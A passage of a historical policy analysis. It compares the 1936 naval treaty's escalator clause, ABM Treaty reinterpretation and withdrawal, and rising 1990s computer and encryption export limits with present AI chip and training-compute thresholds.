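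This clause depended on whether Japan had agreed to the limit, and everyone could see that it had not, so nobody needed to know anything about Japanese ships to apply it. In June the United States tried once more, asking Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). On 10 July it announced 16-inch guns for its two new battleships.

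Britain could not take advantage of the higher limit so quickly. Heavy guns took so long to make that the Admiralty had to order those for its 1937 ships by late 1936, before Japan had answered and months before the treaty released Britain from the lower limit. All five battleships of the King George V class therefore carried 14-inch guns, as the historian Matthew Wright explains in an article for Navy General Board.

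### Silence as evidence

In March 1937 the Washington Herald was already reporting rumours that Japan planned one or two 45,000-ton "floating fortresses" with 18-inch guns, in an article reprinted in U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937). Officials had no good way to check, because the older treaties had expired and the head of the British Admiralty told Parliament in June that Britain and Japan no longer exchanged naval information. According to Poverty Bay Herald's *Mounting Big Guns* (1937), the prevailing view in Washington in July was that Japan did not want guns above 16 inches and had refused the 14-inch limit only because it lacked equality with Britain and the United States.

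On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances that it was keeping within the limits. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. If Japan did not answer, or did not give the assurances, Britain would assume that Japan was building larger ships or had authorised them.

Japan refused a week later. It objected that it had never signed the treaty, and that refusing to disclose its plans was not evidence of oversized ships. Papers Past's *Naval Building* quotes the Japanese reply as seeing "no logical reasoning" in that assumption. Japan offered instead to discuss limits on the total size of fleets. Japanese naval circles later gave a different reason for withholding its plans, saying that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy.

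The American government privately shared some of these doubts. On 8 March Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, cabled London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Article 25 had been triggered (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). France could not establish the facts either. Norman Davis wanted to use Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances, because he thought the United States could not certify what Japan was building. The US Navy preferred Article 25, according to Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*. The choice mattered because Article 26 would not have allowed larger ships.

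Hull gave way on the article but wanted different wording. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed to say that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports they had received. The British note, published on 1 April, gave much the same reason. The parties relied on Japan's diplomatic response because they could not establish what was happening in its shipyards.

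The inference was correct, as Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, four months before Hull's cable. The ship would displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns. But the refusal was weak evidence, because Japan had reasons to stay silent whatever it was building. If it would have refused either way, the refusal added nothing to the rumours. Some AI companies' policies let them loosen safeguards when a rival does, and these companies would face the same difficulty if the rival kept its work secret.

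There was one chance to avoid escalation. Before the notices went out, the Japanese ambassador in London asked what assurances would make it unnecessary. British officials suggested that Japan promise it was not building anything outside the limits and did not then intend to, state maximum figures, and give advance warning of any change. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the British were not hopeful. By then, an honest answer from Japan would have confirmed the suspicion that it was building outside the limits.

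### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Article 25 allowed a party to depart from the treaty's limits only as far as it thought its security required. But nobody outside Japan knew how large the Yamato was, so the three governments had no figure to match and based the new limit on what they wanted for themselves.

The United States wanted no upper limit. France feared that unrestricted building would spread to its European rivals and to smaller types of ship. Britain had practical reasons for restraint, because its home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide, and a British design of 45,000 tons would probably be wider. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British delegates argued at a meeting on 12 April that even a high limit was better than none.

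The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June, 90 days after Britain and the United States published their notices, that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The British government admitted that this was higher than it had wanted, but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain added that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, and Italy acceded to the main one in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

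The consultation therefore changed the American position. In March Hull had insisted that the United States would not accept a ceiling at any time during the life of the treaty, but in June it accepted one. The British also saw little reason to copy American ships. *Naval Expansion* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1938) reprinted a comment that the British public could no longer imagine a war with the United States.

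The clause did much less to help the other powers keep pace with Japan. The new limits were about 19,000 tons below the Yamato's displacement and two inches below the caliber of its guns. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported a warning from Tokyo that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, but Japan had already begun building them. War in Europe in 1939 then let the belligerents suspend their obligations. In 1940 the United States ordered battleships of about 60,000 tons, which it never built.

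### Defences that nobody had invented

The ABM Treaty had no expiry date. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972, together with the SALT I freeze on missile launchers, and each promised not to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles. They reasoned that a country facing a strong defence would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

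Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. The parties could test fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges.

The negotiators knew that a laser or a particle beam might one day replace an interceptor, so they attached Agreed Statement D to the treaty. If anyone created ABM systems based on "other physical principles", with components that could replace the existing ones, the parties would discuss specific limits on them in the treaty's standing commission and adopt any limits they agreed on by amendment.

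The statement did not define "other physical principles" or specify when a system had been "created". The meaning of "development" was also unclear. American officials told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a prototype or experimental model reached field testing, so laboratory research was allowed. Outsiders could observe field testing, but someone still had to decide whether a given device was a component of a defence or only an experiment.

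### The broad and narrow readings

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, that aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete. It included lasers and other weapons in space. Successive administrations had said the treaty allowed the United States to research such weapons but not to test them in space.

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had prepared the case for this *broad reading*. He argued that Article II defined ABM systems by listing the components of 1972, so the bans in Articles III and V covered only those components. In his view, future systems fell under Agreed Statement D alone, which mentioned limits on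 deployment, so developing and testing them was legal, even in space. Sofaer added that the parties would not have needed Agreed Statement D if the treaty's articles already covered future systems.

Supporters of the *narrow reading* replied that Article II defined a system by its purpose, and that the word "currently" introduced examples. On this reading, Article V banned lasers in space as well as rockets. Agreed Statement D still had a use, because fixed, land-based lasers were legal to develop and test, and the statement made clear that nobody could deploy them without an amendment. Its opening words also supported the narrow reading. They gave its purpose as ensuring "the obligation not to deploy ABM systems", which makes little sense unless that obligation already applied to future systems.

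Both sides could cite the negotiating record. Soviet delegates had resisted discussing unknown technologies for much of the talks, which Sofaer took as a sign that they had never accepted a ban on testing such technologies. Most of the American negotiators disagreed with him, although Paul Nitze, a member of the 1972 delegation who now advised Reagan, came to support the broad reading. Raymond Garthoff, another member of that delegation, concluded in *Policy Versus the Law* (1987) that both governments had agreed to the narrow reading. The treaty's text favors the narrow reading, and the Nixon administration had presented that reading to the Senate.

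Allied governments and many in Congress objected, and within days the administration retreated in practice. On 14 October the secretary of state, George Shultz, said that the broad reading was fully justified but that the programme would continue to follow the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and rejected the broad reading in 1987, and Congress then withheld money for tests that depended on it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

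The party that wanted to exceed the treaty's limit was able to reinterpret that limit, but Congress, rather than anything in the treaty, stopped it from acting on the new interpretation. Restraint was also easier because few of the weapons were developed enough for the tests in dispute.

A more concrete rule in the same treaty worked better. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, that broke both conditions. Soviet officials at first disputed its function, calling it a space-tracking station, but its position and direction were not open to argument. They admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

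### A line in kilometres per second

The next dispute was over defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty permitted these defences, but Article VI prohibited giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". It did not define which missiles counted as strategic. After Iraq fired Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles, and some of its designs came close to the undefined limit.

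American and Russian negotiators spent almost four years trying to measure it. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreements:

- A defence whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second was legal, provided that nobody tested it against a target missile faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.
- A defence with faster interceptors was subject to the same limits on test targets, but the agreement did not declare it legal. Each party would judge its own system. The agreement also banned interceptors in space for this purpose.

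The target's speed and range measure much the same thing, because a missile must leave faster to travel farther. Ignoring air resistance and treating the whole boost as happening at the Earth's surface, the lowest speed that reaches a distance *d* is

*v* = √(*gR* × 2*s*/(1 + *s*)), where *s* = sin(*d*/2*R*),

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *R* is the Earth's radius. This gives speeds of about 3.0 kilometres per second for a range of 1,000 kilometres, 5.2 for 3,500, and 7.2 for an intercontinental range of 10,000. The limit on targets was therefore well below the speed of an intercontinental missile.

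These figures let each side judge capability by test flights, which both could track. But they were only proxies, because an interceptor that had hit only slower targets might still hit a faster one, particularly with help from sensors in space. The range figure was also imperfect, since SALT I had counted an older Soviet submarine missile as strategic although its range was only about 3,000 kilometres. The agreements left the hardest cases, the fastest interceptors, to the judgment of the country building them.

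The new line never took effect. Many Republican senators opposed the agreements, some because they wanted the ABM Treaty to end, and President Clinton did not submit the agreements for approval. The Russian parliament approved them in 2000 and made START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads, conditional on the United States approving them too. START II never entered into force either.

### Leaving for "supreme interests"

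Article XV let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and describe the events. The other party could not challenge the decision, and no court or commission reviewed it. Many arms control treaties have a similar clause.

The United States had tried in 1972 to make the phrase "supreme interests" more specific. Its delegation declared that failure to agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise those interests and justify withdrawal. No such agreement had been reached by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years.

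President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. He cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and to terrorists, and said some of those states were developing long-range missiles. Russia had done nothing to trigger the withdrawal. President Putin called the decision a mistake but did not regard it as a threat to Russian security. Some members of Congress sued, arguing that the president could not withdraw from a treaty on his own, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and work began on an interceptor site in Alaska two days later.

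Whether "extraordinary events" had taken place depended on how much warning a country needed. North Korea, the most advanced of the states that worried American planners, did not flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017. But a defence takes years to build, and a government that waited for the first test would start too late, as Britain would have done with its guns in 1936. The clause set no standard for this and required only that the withdrawing party decide for itself that such events had occurred.

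### How much restraint did the treaties provide?

The two approaches differed most in what happened if the parties could not agree. Under Article 25 of the naval treaty, every party was free after three months, so those who wanted a limit had to bargain for one. Under Agreed Statement D, new defences stayed undeployed. This favoured restraint, but it gave the party that wanted them a reason to attack the definition, which was vague enough to dispute, unlike a limit of 35,000 tons.

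Neither text fully explains what followed. The naval treaties restrained the powers most in the 1920s, well before the later escalator clauses. Navies scrapped or abandoned dozens of capital ships and built almost no new ones for more than a decade. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), attributes this success to a political settlement in East Asia that accompanied the Washington Treaty, and the later failures to efforts to limit ships without such a settlement. Hall's 1982 thesis on Anglo-American naval rivalry dates the end of naval limitation to 1936. On that view, the orderly increases of 1937 and 1938 came after the main restraint had gone.

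Money may explain the restraint better than the treaties do. Voters in Britain and the United States had little enthusiasm for huge battleships after the First World War, and the Depression reduced what any government could spend. The treaties probably still mattered, because American and Japanese yards had already begun several of the ships at issue in 1921. But Wright notes that only Britain, France and the United States felt bound to meet the limits in the 1930s, while Germany and Italy built battleships of more than 35,000 tons and falsely declared their size. An escalator clause triggered by known construction could do little about rivals who lied or kept silent.

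The ABM Treaty's defenders credit it with thirty years without nationwide missile defences. This may overstate its effect, because the United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, soon after completing it, and judged it not worth the cost. The treaty also failed in its purpose of stopping the growth of offensive forces. Both countries deployed thousands more strategic warheads over the next fifteen years. But it spared each side from planning against a large defence, which may have made the reductions of the 1990s easier to accept.

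The end of the ABM Treaty did not set off an immediate arms race, as some critics had predicted. In May 2002, with the American withdrawal already under way, Bush and Putin signed a treaty to cut deployed warheads. By 2017 the American system in Alaska and California had only 44 interceptors, fewer than the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. The slower effects are harder to dismiss. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, and in 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national shield with interceptors in space, which Article V would have barred the United States from even testing.

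## Why did export limits on computers and encryption keep rising?

American limits on computer exports rose because ordinary computers kept getting faster, whereas the battleship limits of 1936 rose because a rival was building larger ships. Between 1993 and 2002, the threshold for a "high-performance computer", a machine that companies could not freely sell to countries such as Russia and China, rose from 195 million to 190 billion theoretical operations per second. The limit on encryption software also loosened, from 40-bit keys in the early 1990s to almost no limit by 2000.

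### One number for speed

The United States has controlled computer exports since the 1940s, because computers that forecast the weather can also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed approval (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). This requirement became unworkable once manufacturers were selling personal computers by the million, and the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them in January 1985.

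American companies' only serious competitors in the fastest computers were Japanese. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their export controls, at first using a list of about ten named models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The Clinton administration later proposed raising it to 2,000, and the two governments settled on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

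Exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS rating from its design, without running any test. The formula combines how fast the processors carry out operations with the length of the numbers they handle. It leaves out how fast the computer fetches data from memory, which often determines how long a real calculation takes. *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that experts who met in 1997 found actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. In 2006 the government switched to "weighted teraflops", which count only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and give specialised vector processors three times the weight of ordinary ones.

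From January 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included South America and much of Asia and Africa, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
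- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

The next table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, with official notices in *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). The last column covers a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before selling faster machines to Tier 3 countries.

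| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Level for advance notice, and when it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000, under the 1997 law |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500, January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500, August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000, February 2001 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000, March 2001 |
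| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000, March 2002 |
| February 2006 | None | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops, 2006 |

After the separate limit for military buyers in Tier 3 ended in 2000, a Chinese weapons designer and a Chinese bank faced the same limit. Other rules still barred sales to known weapons programmes.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and his colleagues wrote their 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments, which used it to prepare the tier system. They argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military work is impossible or much worse without a fast computer, some country of concern has the skill to do that work, and the government can control the computer.

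These conditions set a lower and an upper bound on any sensible limit. The study's lower bound is the power of the fastest computers that a country of concern can get anyway, by building them or by buying them through channels that nobody can police. It depends on how many machines of a given power manufacturers sell, how small they are, how many dealers handle them, and how easily an owner can upgrade them. The upper bound is the lowest performance that an important military use requires, counting only uses that need more than the lower bound. A limit below the lower bound costs exporters sales without keeping computers from anyone, while a limit above the upper bound releases machines for the military work that the policy should prevent.

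In mid-1995 the study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses needed at least about 7,000, and a group of uses in military operations, including defence against anti-ship missiles and detailed battlefield weather forecasts, needed at least about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would therefore have passed the test. But the study projected that the floor would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

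Once the floor passes the ceiling, no limit can cover the important uses without also restricting computers that anyone can get. If the floor is 7,500, a limit of 7,000 would restrict widely available computers, and a limit of 8,000 would allow exports of computers fast enough for the uses that begin at 7,000. The government can't regain control of those uses later, because a calculation of a given size never needs a faster computer than it did the first time, and better software often lets it run on a slower one. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, on a 958-MTOPS machine. The ceiling then moves up to the next important use above the floor. Controls become pointless when no such use remains, or when the floor is so close to the fastest machines on sale that no limit fits between them.

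Goodman and colleagues suspected that by 2000 most national security uses would be possible on computers that export controls could not effectively restrict. They called this a conjecture and had only about three months for the study. A sequel, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to find a very important use that a country of concern would pursue and for which a computer that could still be controlled would be decisive.

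Neither of the 1996 Tier 3 limits fitted well between the floor and the ceiling. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers was at the ceiling, and the floor was about to rise past it. The 2,000 limit for military buyers was far below the floor, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) records that officials could not explain to auditors how they had chosen it. That limit might still have slowed military buyers down, but only if sellers could identify them.

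### How soon a desktop reaches the limit

In January 1993, an ordinary machine with an Intel 486 chip ran at about 12.5 MTOPS, according to Washington Monthly. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to the GAO. At the midpoint of 3,500, speed rose 280-fold in 91 months, doubling every 11.2 months on average.

At that pace, the number of months after January 1993 at which a desktop reaches a fixed limit *L* is

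*t* = 11.2 × log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/12.5).

For the 2,000 MTOPS limit on military buyers, the formula gives 82 months, or late 1999, so a limit that took effect in January 1996 would have covered ordinary new desktops within four years. For 7,000 MTOPS, it gives the middle of 2001. But progress slowed after 2000, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the real date was probably two or three years later. The estimate also compares a common machine with the fastest chip, which makes progress look somewhat faster than it was. Even so, at the pace of the 1990s, raising a limit tenfold kept it above ordinary desktops for only about three more years.

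Clustering shortened the time further. The rules applied to single machines, but an engineer can divide a large calculation among many small networked computers. On paper, eight of the chips sold in August 2000 equalled the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS, and twenty reached 70,000. Clusters of that power had already been built from parts anyone could buy, and an Indian institution on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers was advertising a cluster design. A limit on single machines can prevent this only if it is low enough to cover the ordinary parts, and limits on AI chips face the same difficulty.

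Adding up the performance of its chips overstates what a cluster can do, because its machines lose time passing data to one another. Scientists at Los Alamos told the auditors that clusters were easier to build than to run, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single high-performance computer. In 2000 the auditors called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters, but in GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) they objected to a higher limit because it would let countries buy computers that they had struggled to build. Both claims can be true, but then a limit on single machines still had some value, because it slowed and inconvenienced weapons programmes.

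### Congress adds a waiting period

The first sales under the 1996 rules caused a scandal. Exporters illegally shipped 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute. The rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which could be difficult in China because sometimes only the American government had the necessary information. The Commerce Department issued 395 export licences for computers in fiscal 1995 but only 42 in fiscal 1997.

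Congress responded in November 1997 with a section of the annual defence act that required exporters to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The Commerce Department had to check on each such computer after delivery. The president could still raise the notice threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of the controls, called the requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally" (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997).

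The law, reprinted in *Title 50—War and National Defense*, required the president's report to cover whether other countries sold computers of the proposed power, every significant military use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. The first subject corresponds to the floor in the Stanford test, and the other two to the ceiling. But the law did not make a higher limit depend on the report's findings. When the waiting period ended, the new level took effect unless Congress passed another law to stop it.

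The delay soon meant that a new limit could be outdated almost as soon as it took effect. President Clinton sent Congress a report on 30 August 2000 proposing to raise the notice level to 28,000 MTOPS, and the change took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had proposed 85,000 MTOPS, and Congress had cut the wait to 60 days, so the 28,000 level lasted only 22 days, until 20 March. Clinton had asked for a one-month wait, according to the White House (2000), and had told his advisers to review the limits every six months.

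In January 2001 his administration concluded that there were no "meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", as quoted in IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. The administration kept the limits because the 1997 law required them, but recommended that Congress repeal that law. The House voted against repeal in May 2003, by 217 to 207.

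### What the auditors found

The auditors' complaint about the floor changed. In 1998 they found that the Stanford study had offered no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and other suppliers had export controls too, so Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. In 2000 the auditors found that the president's reports had understated how hard computing power was to control, because the reports ignored how powerful clusters had become.

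The 2002 increase rested on a forecast that proved wrong. The administration expected ten named companies to be selling large numbers of servers early that year, each with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips and a performance of nearly 190,000 MTOPS. When the auditors called the ten companies, only Unisys was making such a server. The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not assessed foreign supply itself. Demand was also low. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15.

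Every audit found the analysis of military uses inadequate. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the proposed limit. In 2002, Defense Department officials said that the market and their view of what they could control, not military uses, had determined the new figure. Yet computers at or below that figure met 98 percent of the department's needs. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the report to Congress left out a consequence of changing the measure in 2006: the new limit freed all but one of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed under strict conditions since 2002.

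The Defense Department replied that a full list of military uses was impractical because there were so many and they changed so quickly. It added that computers last only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. The auditors answered that a machine too old for the American government could still help another country's weapons programme. They also noted that the president had not told Congress in his report that the requirement was impractical, or mentioned any request to change it. They recommended that Congress insist on a full assessment before any further increase. GAO marks that recommendation "not implemented" on its website.

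### Encryption: from 40 bits to any length

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker without a better method must try the possible keys one by one. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Browser makers therefore sold a version with strong encryption in the United States and one with weak encryption abroad.

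An export limit on key length must allow keys long enough to keep out criminals and competitors, or foreign customers will buy something else, but short enough for American intelligence agencies to break. Both conditions can hold only while governments have far more computing power than everyone else. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations.

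Three months earlier, the Clinton administration had announced that from the start of 1997 a company could export products with 56-bit keys for up to two years if it promised to develop key recovery. Under key recovery, police with legal authority can obtain a spare copy of a key. Each permission lasted six months, and renewal depended on the company's progress. In November 1996, Clinton signed an order providing for controls that would promote both strong encryption and key recovery. He also declared that exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, so the availability of those products was not a reason to loosen the limit.

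The extra 16 bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 65,536. If attackers had relied on desktop computers, which doubled in speed about every 11 months, the longer keys should have stayed secure about 15 years longer. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

Companies that had not delivered key recovery were supposed to lose permission to export 56-bit products when the two years ended. Instead, the administration announced in September 1998 that it would drop the condition for those products, and it published the new rule on 31 December, just before the deadline. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length, after a single technical review, to every country except seven that it accused of supporting terrorism. The expiry clause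 failed as a threat because enforcing it would have returned American companies to 40-bit keys, which a student had already publicly shown to be weak, and because few foreign customers wanted a product that kept a spare key for the American police.

### Erosion or sound updating?

The best evidence for updating comes from measuring the computer limit against the machines of its day:

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Mass-market machine or chip (MTOPS) | Limit divided by machine |
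|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 195 | 12.5 | About 16 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 7 to 9 |
| 2004 | 190,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 | 16 to 32 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold, but it stayed roughly 7 to 32 times the power of a common computer. A limit frozen at 2,000 MTOPS would have required licences for office desktops by the year 2000, and officials would have spent their time on those instead of on supercomputers. Other governments also saw little point in low limits. In 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, had 33 member countries, and only the United States and Britain opposed ending controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS. Acting alone, the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, but the group adopted the same figure that December.

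This defence assumes the aim was to keep rivals a certain distance behind. If the aim was to keep them from particular weapons work, the relevant figure is the thousandfold increase, because designing a bomb doesn't take more computing power when desktops improve. An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons, could make better use of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

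Critics can add that the government helped create the floor. The Stanford study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after companies began selling it openly. American companies supplied most of the world's computers, so each higher limit helped spread the machines that justified the next one. Tighter rules might have slowed this spread, but not for long, because companies were selling large numbers of computers the size of a desk drawer to countries that needed no licence.

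The 1999 and 2000 increases look mostly like sound updating, because the chips that justified them already existed or were only months away. The 2002 increase is closer to erosion. The administration raised the limit before the forecast market had appeared, mainly to suit the industry that had supplied the forecast. The encryption limit had lost its value by 1998, but the promise of key recovery clearly eroded, because the government waived it when it fell due.

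The duty to examine military uses eroded most. Successive administrations could have accepted that they had lost control of a class of computers and still told Congress which weapons work those computers made easier, so that the armed forces could prepare. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. Indexing would have avoided repeated arguments over the number, but it follows only the floor, so it would have raised the limit past one military use after another without anyone having to decide whether that was acceptable.

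## Are chip and training-compute thresholds for AI going the same way?

Chip and training-compute thresholds for AI are only partly going the same way. The United States tightened its limit on AI chip sales in 2023, but since 2025 has loosened it by licensing sales above the limit. The training-compute thresholds in European and American law are still at their original numbers, but better algorithms are weakening them because developers can now get the same ability from fewer operations.

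### A chip limit meant to stand still

The computer limits of the 1990s rose to stay a certain distance above ordinary machines. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach for advanced chips. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals and the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed limit suits this aim because the chips it permits fall further behind the best ones every year.

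The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The A100, a chip from the market leader Nvidia, could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992.

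Since a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, Nvidia needed to change only one. It cut the data link's speed to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processing power intact, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-link condition. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, and a score of 1,600 was enough if the chip also had a "performance density" of 5.92, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stopped companies from avoiding the rule by splitting one large chip into smaller ones that each scored below 4,800. A third of an A100 would score 1,664, but its density would still be about 6.

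The department also wanted notice of sales in a lower band, which began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, fell just below this band, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Data link (GB per second) | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
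|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |

Like the old MTOPS rating, the processing score leaves out how fast a chip reads its memory. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can answer questions, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. So although the H20 was poor for training, it was much better for running models than its score suggested. The Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

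### Licences above the limit

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue, which gave it a financial interest in approving sales.

The Commerce Department carried this out in January 2026 without changing the 4,800 threshold. Chips above it still needed a licence, but the department would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X scores 20,912 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The 21,000 limit is so close to the MI325X's score that officials probably decided which chips to include first and then set the limits to fit them.

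The United States approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster than the chips were delivered. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the department's export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, which went to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

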